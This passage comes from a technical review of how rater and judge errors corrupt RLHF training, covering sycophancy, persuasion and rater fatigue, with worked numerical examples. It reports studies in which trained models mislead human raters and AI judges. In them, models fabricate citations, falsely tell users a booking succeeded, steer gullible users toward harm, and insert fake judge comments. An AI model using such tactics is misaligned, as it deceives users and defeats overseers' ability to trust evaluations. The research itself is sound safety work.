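A higher false-positive rate does not show that the raters changed. Suppose raters accept 30% of clumsy wrong answers and 80% of polished ones, both before and after training. If the share of wrong answers that are polished rises from 22% before training to 70% afterwards, the false-positive rate rises from 41% to 65%, as in the first row of the table.

A slight preference among raters is enough to cause such a shift. If raters prefer polished answers to clumsy ones 60% of the time, polished answers score 0.42 higher, and at β = 5 their share rises from 22% to 70%.

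This kind of rater resembles the corruption function of Everitt and colleagues, which stays fixed while the agent moves to the states where the corruption does the most damage. The corruption is still agent-influenced, because the number of errors depends on the policy. A developer who measures a single flip rate for all false-belief prompts would therefore be wrong to assume that it will hold after training. The developer could predict the new rate by knowing how raters react to every possible answer, but that would require ratings of answers that the base policy almost never gives.

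### The story that the reward model never saw

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended effect of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. They had planned to build on the experiment but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time. They examined the code and found two problems with the reading task.

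The first was that neither reward model was given the passage. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the argument was correct.

The second was that the policy was rarely given enough of the passage to work out the answer. The code cut passages to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. It was a fairly reliable judge of this, since it had answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full passages.

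Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. (An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%.) The policy also stopped favouring one letter.

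To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues put the two problems back and kept the other changes. Accuracy then barely rose above chance, so the full passage explains most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, although it had when they reran the original set-up. This result does not support their claim that the original decline was due entirely to the missing information, because the decline disappeared while the information was still missing. The newer model or the reasoning step must have made a difference, and they did not test these separately. A reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance is also close to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

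They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would find the corrected model's remaining errors more convincing than the untrained model's. They also did not rerun the programming task, or the reading task with the other reward model.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the passage out deliberately, because they wanted the reward model to reflect that raters with limited time cannot check a long text for every answer. They added that common training software also shortens inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They still describe the effect as unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper mentions neither the shortened passages nor the missing ones.

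### What survives the dispute

The human measurements are still valid. Raters who tried hard and had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the experiment no longer shows that this happens when the reward model can check answers and the policy has the information it needs to answer correctly.

The programming result is the least affected. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the program. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The more likely cause is that the reward relied on two easy tests, a weakness the raters shared.

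For the reading task, the dispute makes the evidence favor the partial-view model more and persuasion less. A reward model that is not given the passage is a rater to whom all passages look the same, so its labels cannot depend on whether the answer is right. Training can then raise only the apparent quality of the answers, which amounts to deceptive inflation. The human raters also had a partial view. They had three minutes, but a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute.

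The policy's lack of information also matters, although the partial-view model leaves it out. Being right was an effective way for the policy to earn a higher score when it could read the whole passage and the reward model could check it, but when neither had the passage, almost the only way was to make a better-sounding argument. Persuasion may therefore grow mainly on tasks that are too hard for the model to get right and for the rater to check.

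In the worked example of a second round of labels, the share of swayed choices was assumed to rise from 40% to 60%. The increases in the table are about as large, but they come from experiments in which raters judged single answers rather than comparing them, and in which the policy could gain little by answering correctly. A developer with well-informed raters could reasonably expect a smaller rise.

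### Judges with and without the source

In experiments, AI judges detected errors much more accurately when they could see the evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three AI judges to find errors in text that was based on source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the text, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the source. Seeing the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

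In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give a cost. A judge that had not seen the passages found nothing wrong with this careful-sounding answer in three runs. When shown the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

Kumar and colleagues also had a model revise its answers in response to a judge's comments. On a test of following instructions, comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions reduced the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, and each further round lowered it more. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%. The decline shows how quickly poor feedback can do damage when a system keeps acting on it, although the model was not being trained here.

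When the judges saw only the most relevant 11% of the source, they found 98% as many errors as they did with the full text. If this holds for people, a developer could help hurried raters a great deal by showing them the few most relevant paragraphs, provided that the policy does not select them.

### Do released models show the same pattern?

Wen and colleagues saw their trained model invent evidence, and released models do so too. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some from before and some after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before this training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate only in the versions that had received this training.

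Raters who do not look up the citations might reward this behaviour. Naboulsi fitted a preference model using only surface features, such as the number of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The model scored the trained versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

But this does not show that ratings caused the fabrication. Before collecting data, Naboulsi predicted that training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and the results did not support this. Models may also invent citations because they have learned to follow instructions. To settle the question, an experiment would have to change the reward during training and measure whether the fabrication rate changes too.

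*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to such a test, because it compares the same model before and after RLHF. It reports that the share of answers that received the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark where the assistant discusses products for sale, four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and *paltering*, the use of true statements to give a false impression. These results alone do not show that the language misled evaluators into giving higher ratings.

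Ratings can also strengthen an unwanted trait without misleading anyone, as Hahm and colleagues showed for traits that accompany good answers.

### Users whom the model can recognise

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people. They think this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback, as with the GPT-4o update, but they distinguish such training from training on paid annotators' ratings. Carroll had earlier helped study the danger with simulated users.

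In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. After each round, the researchers collected ratings of the latest version and trained it again. In the four kinds of conversation, users talked about personal problems, tried to book a trip, asked whether to do something risky or discussed politics.

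The language model started with safety training and at first behaved well in most conversations. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement, and to agree strongly with any political view. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user could not see it. Users tended to react badly when told of an error, so the language model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The partial-view model allows for hiding a failure, but here the language model also told the user something false.

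All of these users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the conversations about personal problems with a mixture of users. Most gave sensible ratings, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

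The running example shows why it matters that the model can tell users apart. Suppose 98% of users prefer the correction 80% of the time, and the other 2% prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, users overall prefer the correction 78.8% of the time, and at β = 5 the trained policy agrees with the false belief in 0.06% of false-belief prompts. If it can, it agrees with the false beliefs of the 2% in 99.8% of such prompts and with those of the other users in 0.04%.

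Williams and colleagues see this as the main difference between users and paid annotators. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Annotators who write their own prompts and chat with the model fall in between, because they also reveal some information about themselves.

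This kind of targeting is hard to notice. A random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including nobody from a 2% minority. The minority's corrupted labels would also fit within most overall corruption budgets, even if every label from that group were corrupted. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with a user population that was 2% susceptible scored the same as the original.

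### Remedies that helped in some places and not in others

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have overestimated the model's safety.

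The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from claiming that the booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to catch this behavior.

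These experiments show what behaviour training can find if some users reward it, but not how many real users reward it. Williams and colleagues call one of their four set-ups unrealistic, and they did not test real people because of the cost and ethical problems. The simulated users followed the same instructions in every round, so the ratings became less reliable because the model changed, as in the example of clumsy and polished answers.

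### Judges that cannot change

When the rater is an AI judge, researchers can keep it the same by freezing its parameters. Any change in its error rate must then come from the answers.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a judge's verdicts about the model's own answers to grade-school maths problems. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The original, frozen judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after one round. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this rate rose from 60% to 89%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, whose judge was the strictest at the start, it rose from 44% to 93%, the highest of the three.

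The study includes a control like that of Wen and colleagues, in which the same training method rewarded the model for correct answers instead of for the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the judge became no more lenient. The model's errors became more convincing only when training rewarded it for convincing the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found the same with a much stronger model and harder problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the verdicts of a smaller, frozen judge. The model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The model learned to use an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed and to add comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through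 training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is so easy to learn because a trick that exploits the judge may work on every problem, whereas mathematical skills apply only to some. When they cut the training data to a fifth, the model rewarded for correct answers lost more accuracy on new problems than the model rewarded by the judge lost in approval.

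In a preliminary experiment, the judge was asked to choose the better of two solutions instead of assessing one, and the policy learned to exploit it even faster. A comparison cancels only influences that affect both answers equally.

Adding a critic, a second copy of the policy trained to argue that the solution was wrong, did help. The judge read both sides, and its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The policy's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers. More importantly, its accuracy did not collapse afterwards.

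However, the critic could itself be persuasive. Without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing more, so Kenton and colleagues capped it at 150 words. They expect players trained this way to exploit the judge unless developers constrain them. They also warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to spot on questions without a clear right answer.

### Can a better judge solve the problem?

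In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with judges of several sizes. A stronger judge, whose preferences the smaller ones had learned to imitate, also scored the policies. Nearly all the policies eventually got close to the highest possible score from the judge they had trained with. When the training judge scored without reasoning first, the stronger judge's scores rose for a while and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

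When the judges reasoned before scoring, the stronger judge's scores kept rising, which looked like success. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive the stronger judge too. The same deception worked on a public benchmark that used a different model as its judge. They would have missed the problem by only comparing the two judges' scores. A second judge is therefore a poor check on the first if the same tactics work on both.

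Optimisation appears to find much more effective tactics than people write by hand. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive phrases, such as flattery or appeals to authority, to otherwise identical maths solutions. This raised AI judges' scores for wrong solutions by up to 8% on average. Larger judges were not much more resistant, and warning the judges did not remove the effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, one round of training raised the false-positive rate by 24 to 49 percentage points, a much larger effect, though the measures differ. A developer who tests a judge only with hand-written flattery may badly underestimate how effective the tactics found by training will be.

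A judge can avoid being persuaded by committing to its own answer before it sees the model's. The model's presentation then makes no difference, but the judge's own answer may be wrong. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that optimisation against such a judge converges on the judge's committed answers, including the wrong ones. Selection can therefore still exploit the judge's fixed errors, even though the judge is no longer open to influence.

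The same approach would work for people only on questions they can answer themselves. It would also take longer, since a rater with three minutes to check an argument about a long passage does not have time to work out the answer first.

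## Do raters get worse as they tire? The evidence on fatigue

In the experiments on persuasion, errors rose because the answers changed. Tiredness could also raise errors, even if the answers stay the same. Someone who has been reading model answers for two hours may judge the next pair less accurately than the first. If tiredness only makes choices more random, more data can make up for it. But tired raters may also rely on easily seen signs of quality, such as length, confidence and tidy formatting, and their errors would then favour answers with those signs.

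### Three effects in one formula

Suppose a rested rater gives answer A the score r(A). We can write a tired rater's score for the same answer as

s + k × r(A) + w × cue(A)

The shift s makes the rater harsher or more lenient toward every answer. The consistency k is 1 for a rested rater and falls toward 0 as choices become haphazard. The cue is some easily visible feature, and w is the weight that the rater gives it beyond what it deserves. Under Bradley–Terry,

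P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[k × (r(A) − r(B)) + w × (cue(A) − cue(B))]))

The shift cancels because both answers receive it. Single ratings keep it, although decoupled approval would remove it.

In the running example, rested raters prefer the correction 80% of the time, a score gap of 1.386. Suppose tiredness halves their consistency, and the agreeing answer sounds more confident, which is worth one unit of log-odds:

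| Consistency k | Cue weight w | Preference for the correction | Agreement after training at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 66.7% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 59.5% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 42.4% | 67% |

Halving consistency has the same effect on this pair as random flips at a rate of 22%. If every rater is equally tired, halving consistency halves every score gap, and doubling β restores the original policy. Neither halved consistency nor the confidence cue reverses the majority alone, but together they do, because the cue only has to outweigh what is left of the true preference. Tiredness can therefore make raters' liking for confidence harmful even if that liking gets no stronger.

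Usually only some of the labels come from tired raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* models the observed preference as p + fδ, where p is the preference in the normal state, f is the share of labels given in the altered state, and δ is the change that state causes. In the last row of the table, δ is −0.376. If half the labels on these pairs come from such raters, the observed preference for the correction is 61.2% and the trained policy agrees in 4.2% of false-belief prompts. The majority preference reverses once tired raters supply about 80% of the labels.

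Raters who share shifts and working conditions may also err together. The same paper calculates that labels from 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give only as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. That correlation is an assumption, because nobody has measured it among preference raters.

### Experiments on sustained attention

Most evidence on how performance changes with time on task comes from vigilance experiments, in which people watch a long stream of stimuli for occasional targets. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in performance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause is still disputed after more than 75 years. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically appears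 within 20–35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15, and that it comes sooner in harder tasks. Early work cited in *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* found that detection accuracy fell by 10–15% after about half an hour.

These experiments can separate two of the three effects. People may become more reluctant to report a target, which corresponds to the shift s, or worse at telling targets from other stimuli, which corresponds to lower consistency. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the decline comes from greater reluctance. If the same were true of raters, comparisons would cancel much of the damage.

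But the ability to tell stimuli apart can fall too. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a large drop in this ability (a standardised effect size of 1.09) during an 18-minute task with 900 trials. The drop was only 0.40 among participants who received periodic feedback on their performance, so some of the decline seems to depend on how the work is organised.

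Rating answers is a very different task. Those participants had 1.2 seconds per trial, whereas raters usually read at their own pace. Even vigilance tasks that researchers class as cognitive can be very simple, such as spotting the digit zero among blurry digits, an example given in *The vigilance decrement*. If the figures did carry over, the loss of consistency alone would do limited harm. A fall of 15 percentage points, from 80% to 65%, would lead the trained policy to agree in 1.9% of false-belief prompts. A stream of digits has nothing like a confident tone, so these experiments provide no evidence about reliance on cues.

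### Long annotation jobs

Studies of paid annotation are closer to preference rating, but they disagree about whether quality falls. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed long-term crowdworkers who described images, answered questions about them and verified answers. Their accuracy fell by an average of 1.5%, which was not statistically significant, and they got faster with practice. One suggested explanation is that they stopped or took a break when they felt tired. Raters with a quota or a fixed shift may not be able to do this.

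Agreement fell steeply in a much smaller project, in which three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students' agreement dropped from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also gave longer runs of identical labels, which may mean they were labelling without much thought.

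Tiredness is only one possible cause of the decline. Agreement was not clearly linked to how fast the students worked and hardly varied with tweet length. It was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches stretched over more days, partly because of tests and deadlines. The students could not see one another's labels, but near-perfect agreement within a minute could mean that they sometimes worked side by side. In that case the early figures were too high, and the true decline was smaller.

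Raters who stop paying attention would do less harm in comparisons. If the order of the answers is random, clicking on the same side every time only flips labels at random.

### Studies of preference raters

Preference raters are inconsistent even without a long session. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, this is the rate we would expect if raters had an 80% chance of choosing one particular answer each time, independently of their earlier choice. When the original preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases.

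de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 people read the answers they compared. The text was blurred except where a participant pointed the mouse. Participants often skipped the ends of answers, especially of the answers they rejected. A serious error in the last paragraph is therefore easier to miss than one in the first. Yet those who disagreed with each other had read about as much of the text as those who agreed (57% and 58% of the words), and had read slightly more slowly. As with the Setswana tweets, speed was a poor guide to reliability.

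Each participant made only ten comparisons, so this skimming was probably a habit, not a result of fatigue. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to assign the same pairs at random to the beginning or end of a long session and know which answers were right, which neither study did.

Inconsistent raters may also lean in a particular direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. But the raters scored items one at a time. If the inconsistent raters were harsher or more lenient about everything, asking them to compare items instead would have cancelled the difference. The paper also suggests that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but its analysis does not isolate that effect. The experiments of Wen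 and colleagues do not isolate it either, because the time limits were the same before and after training.

What a rater has just seen can change their feedback in a way that looks like fatigue. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog by scoring each of its moves. They tended to score the same move positively if the dog had behaved badly before, and negatively otherwise. Trainers in earlier studies had given less feedback as learning went on, and the paper points out that either tiredness or a change in standards like this one could explain the decline. A change in standards affects scores for single answers but should largely cancel out when a rater compares two answers.

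AI raters do not tire, but their earlier verdicts can influence later ones if they judge many items in one conversation. *AMEL* (2026) tested three small models on 21 items. When the items were ordered from clearly positive to clearly negative, the share of negative verdicts rose from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth item. *AMEL* attributes this drift to the models' own previous verdicts, but the items were also becoming more negative, and the overall bias was not significant. When positive and negative items were mixed, the verdicts did not drift significantly, although the models gave too many negative verdicts overall.

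### Confidence and length as shortcuts

Raters rely on confidence even when they are paying attention. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer in an uncertain or an authoritative tone, or gave no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error were:

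| Tone of the answers | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them, even though the instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, but the gap between those labels and the crowdworkers' is large.

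Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In a similar experiment, crowdworkers gave planted answers to the wrong prompt a lower rating more than 97% of the time. Checking a fact takes much more effort than noticing that an answer is off topic, so attentive raters can still judge by tone instead. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that w is above zero for rested raters, but they did not measure fatigue, so we don't know whether w rises during a session.

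The task itself can change what raters pay attention to. People who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score gave scores that tracked those errors more closely than other people's scores did.

Length is a weaker cue than the one in the worked example. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and AI judgments of answers in several languages, found that AI judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40–100 words longer, and that people chose it slightly more often. A 60% preference equals 0.405 in log-odds. If a cue of that size favoured the agreeing answer, raters whose consistency had halved would still choose the correction 57% of the time, and the trained policy would agree with the false belief in 9.2% of prompts. Raters would choose the agreeing answer more often than the correction only if their consistency fell below 0.29.

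This calculation treats the whole preference for length as a mistake, but longer answers are sometimes more useful. In the medical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), however, preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria.

### A rater with a hidden state

The formula above describes a rater at one moment. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, model how a rater changes. Their rater has an internal state u, such as a mood, which the learner never observes. It depends on what has happened so far in the *episode*, which for a language model could be one conversation. The rater's satisfaction at each step is

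r(text so far, u, next action)

An action here is the next piece of text the model writes. The learner receives either a rating, which depends on this satisfaction, or a choice between two texts, which depends on the difference in satisfaction.

For their guarantee, Kausik and colleagues assume that the internal state is a fixed but unknown function of the episode so far. They also assume that this function and the reward function belong to known classes. Over T episodes, regret is then at most of the order of

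(pS√(HA) + sum of √(d_E × d_C)) × √T

H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of observable states, A the number of actions, and p the number of points at which the rater gives feedback. The sum runs over those points. d_E measures how hard it is to tell the possible reward functions apart through trial and error, and d_C grows with the number of such functions. A bound of the same form holds for comparisons. Because √T grows more slowly than T, regret per episode shrinks toward zero, so a hidden state does not by itself prevent learning.

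But a learner that ignores the history can fail. In one of their examples, the rater is satisfied only if the system repeats one action until a signal appears and then switches to another. A policy that keeps track of whether the signal has appeared always succeeds, while one that uses only the present state and the time succeeds in at most three quarters of attempts, however much feedback it gets.

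Fatigue does not quite fit this model, because the internal state resets every episode, whereas a tired rater stays tired for the next comparison. We could treat a whole shift as one episode, but that would make H much larger. In another of their examples, d_E grows exponentially with the number of steps. A different algorithm avoids this growth in that example if feedback arrives at every step rather than only at the end.

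A more serious problem is that the model counts the rater's satisfaction as the true reward even when the rater is tired. If a tired rater likes a confident wrong answer, that counts as a success. And if tired raters were easier to please, the best policy might be one that tires them, the weakness Carroll and colleagues found in real-time reward. For training, the true reward should be the satisfaction the rater would feel when rested. We can't learn this from tired raters' labels alone, because rested raters who really do prefer the agreeing answer could also produce a 42.4% preference for the correction.

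### Can long answers tire the rater?

Fatigue is agent-influenced if the trained model's answers cause it. A long answer can be hard to check, which affects how the rater judges that answer, but it causes fatigue only if reading it also impairs the rater's judgment of later answers.

Most of the evidence concerns the answer being judged. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge AI answers to 15 reasoning problems. The professionals caught an estimated 25% of errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. The confidence intervals are wide (36–71% for medium answers, for instance), and only seven of the answers were wrong, so a few unusually hard problems could have produced the pattern. The longest answer had only 150 words. Friedman and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of length from the effects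 of reading time or fatigue.

Evidence for a lasting effect is indirect. Vigilance declines sooner in harder tasks, which suggests that dense answers could tire raters faster. But the programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues spent slightly more time on the trained model's harder-to-read programs and showed no sign of giving up.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to tire raters deliberately, because any benefit from a rater's exhaustion goes to whichever answers are judged later, good or bad. But training rewards length and confidence if raters like them, and fatigue could be a side effect. The incentive is more direct when a user rates a long conversation only at the end, because the reward then also applies to the answers that tired the user.

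A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the side effect could be. Suppose raters judge 50 pairs per session and become tired, as in the last row of the first table, after reading 10,000 words. If each answer is 200 words long, they are tired for half of the pairs, and the trained policy agrees with the false belief in 4.2% of prompts. If training doubles the length of both answers, raters are tired for three quarters of the pairs, and a new policy trained from the same base on the new labels agrees in 23% of prompts. If training triples the length, the new policy agrees in 36%, compared with 30% for the base policy.

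This growth depends on the number of pairs per session being fixed. If sessions end after 20,000 words instead, raters are tired for half of the pairs at any of these lengths, and longer answers only reduce the number of labels per session.

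## Which guarantees remain, and what restores the others

Sycophancy, persuasion and fatigue break different assumptions, so a guarantee may hold under one of them and fail under another. If fatigue only makes raters choose more haphazardly, it breaks few assumptions, but if tired raters also rely on cues such as a confident tone, it breaks most of the assumptions that sycophancy does.

| Result | What it guarantees | Main assumption | What breaks the assumption | What is left |
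|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss, from Chowdhury and colleagues | Regret shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate | Labels flip at random, at one known rate below one half | Sycophancy and persuasion; fatigue if it varies or brings in cues | Protection against misclicks |
| Varying flip rates, from Menon and colleagues | The majority choice stays right on every pair | The flip rate stays below one half and ignores which answer is better | Sycophancy and persuasion; fatigue if it brings in cues | Protection against haphazard choices on hard pairs |
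| Trimming, from Mandal and colleagues | A limited shortfall in true reward | Few wrong labels and good coverage | Any of the three, if errors are common or the affected prompts rare | Protection against a saboteur with few labels |
| Uncertainty weights, from Ni and Lai | Regret per episode shrinks to zero | Wrong labels become rarer as data grows | All three, because raters keep erring | A bound that never reaches zero |
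| Agreement penalty, from Shapira and colleagues | Training does not increase agreement with false beliefs | The developer can detect false beliefs and agreement with them | Persuasion, if answers endorse beliefs too subtly to detect | Agreement no higher than the base policy's |
| Belief-aware learning, from Lang and colleagues | The learner recovers the true return | The developer knows what raters infer, and no ambiguity remains | Sycophancy if raters reward what they know is false; persuasion; fatigue if raters notice less | A remedy for stable, known blind spots |
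| Quantilisation, from Everitt and colleagues | Limited regret per step | Few options have a false reward | Sycophancy and persuasion, if the answers they favour are common | A weak bound |
| Decoupled approval, from Uesato and colleagues | The average update is the same as without corruption | The error does not depend on the answer being rated | Sycophancy and persuasion; fatigue if it brings in cues | Protection against moods and general leniency |
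| Hidden rater states, from Kausik and colleagues | Regret per episode shrinks to zero | The rater's satisfaction is the true reward | All three | A system that satisfies its raters |
| Reference data, from Wei and colleagues | Repeated retraining settles on one outcome | Enough of the data is fixed | None of the three | Stability, but possibly at a bad outcome |

Two negative results hold regardless of why raters make mistakes. Bad outcomes still divide into deceptive inflation and overjustification, as defined by Lang and colleagues. Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem also still applies, so a remedy needs either information from outside the labels or an assumption about the errors.

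### A correction that moves the wrong way

Applying a guarantee outside its assumptions can be worse than doing nothing. In the running example, raters' liking for agreement reverses 32% of the labels on false-belief prompts, which leaves 48% in favour of the correction. Suppose an audit reveals the 32%, but the developer takes these errors for random flips. The correction for random flips then gives

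(0.48 − 0.32) / (1 − 2 × 0.32) = 0.44

although the true figure is 0.80. The formula stretches the distance from one half, but the one-sided errors have already pushed the preference past that point. At β = 5, the trained policy agrees with the false belief in 57% of these prompts, compared with 39% if the developer had left the labels alone.

The developer could instead use a separate error rate for each direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for AI judges that mark answers right or wrong, using a formula that dates from 1978. For comparisons, let a be the share of true choices for the correction that the dataset records as agreement, and b the share of true choices for agreement that it records as correction. Then

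true share = (recorded share − b) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, a is 40% and b is zero, so the formula gives 0.48/0.6 = 0.80. Lee and colleagues assume each item has one right verdict, so the 80% must mean that the correction is the better answer in 80% of pairs, not that informed raters split 80 to 20 on every pair.

Measuring a and b requires trusted labels, and the formula uses them inefficiently. Suppose the developer has 125 trusted labels on false-belief prompts, 100 of which favour the correction. Even with unlimited ordinary labels, the formula's estimate is typically off by 6.5 percentage points, because the estimate of a is rough. Using the trusted labels alone, the error is typically 3.6 points. In this example, the formula saves effort only if the developer can reuse error rates from elsewhere.

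Such reuse is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a mismatch in error rates produces a bias proportional to 1/(1 − a − b), which is large for a poor judge. On biology questions, 1 − a − b for one AI judge was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Sharing error rates between the two models there led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

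Persuasion can cause the same mismatch between rounds of training. In the earlier example of a second round, raters switched away from the correction in 60% of the cases where they would have chosen it, and its recorded share fell to 32%. A developer who still assumed that 40% switched would calculate 0.32/0.6 = 0.53 and conclude that informed raters were nearly indifferent.

### Asking more raters

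Majority voting works well if raters err independently and are right more often than not. If each of five raters has a 60% chance of choosing the correction, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. Training on majority verdicts instead of single labels then reduces how often the model agrees with the false belief from 5.3% to 0.9% at β = 5.

If each rater has a 48% chance of choosing the correction, the majority of five chooses it 46% of the time, and agreement after training rises from 39% to 48%. With 101 raters, the majority chooses it only about a third of the time. This happens even if the raters don't influence one another, as long as a shared bias takes each of them below 50%.

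Even when raters are usually right, they tend to get the same items wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in answers from Google's Gemini. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among an average of 5.5 ratings raised this to 80.6%. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote among five raters with the same accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time.

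Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the verdicts of 100 people per item served as the standard. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

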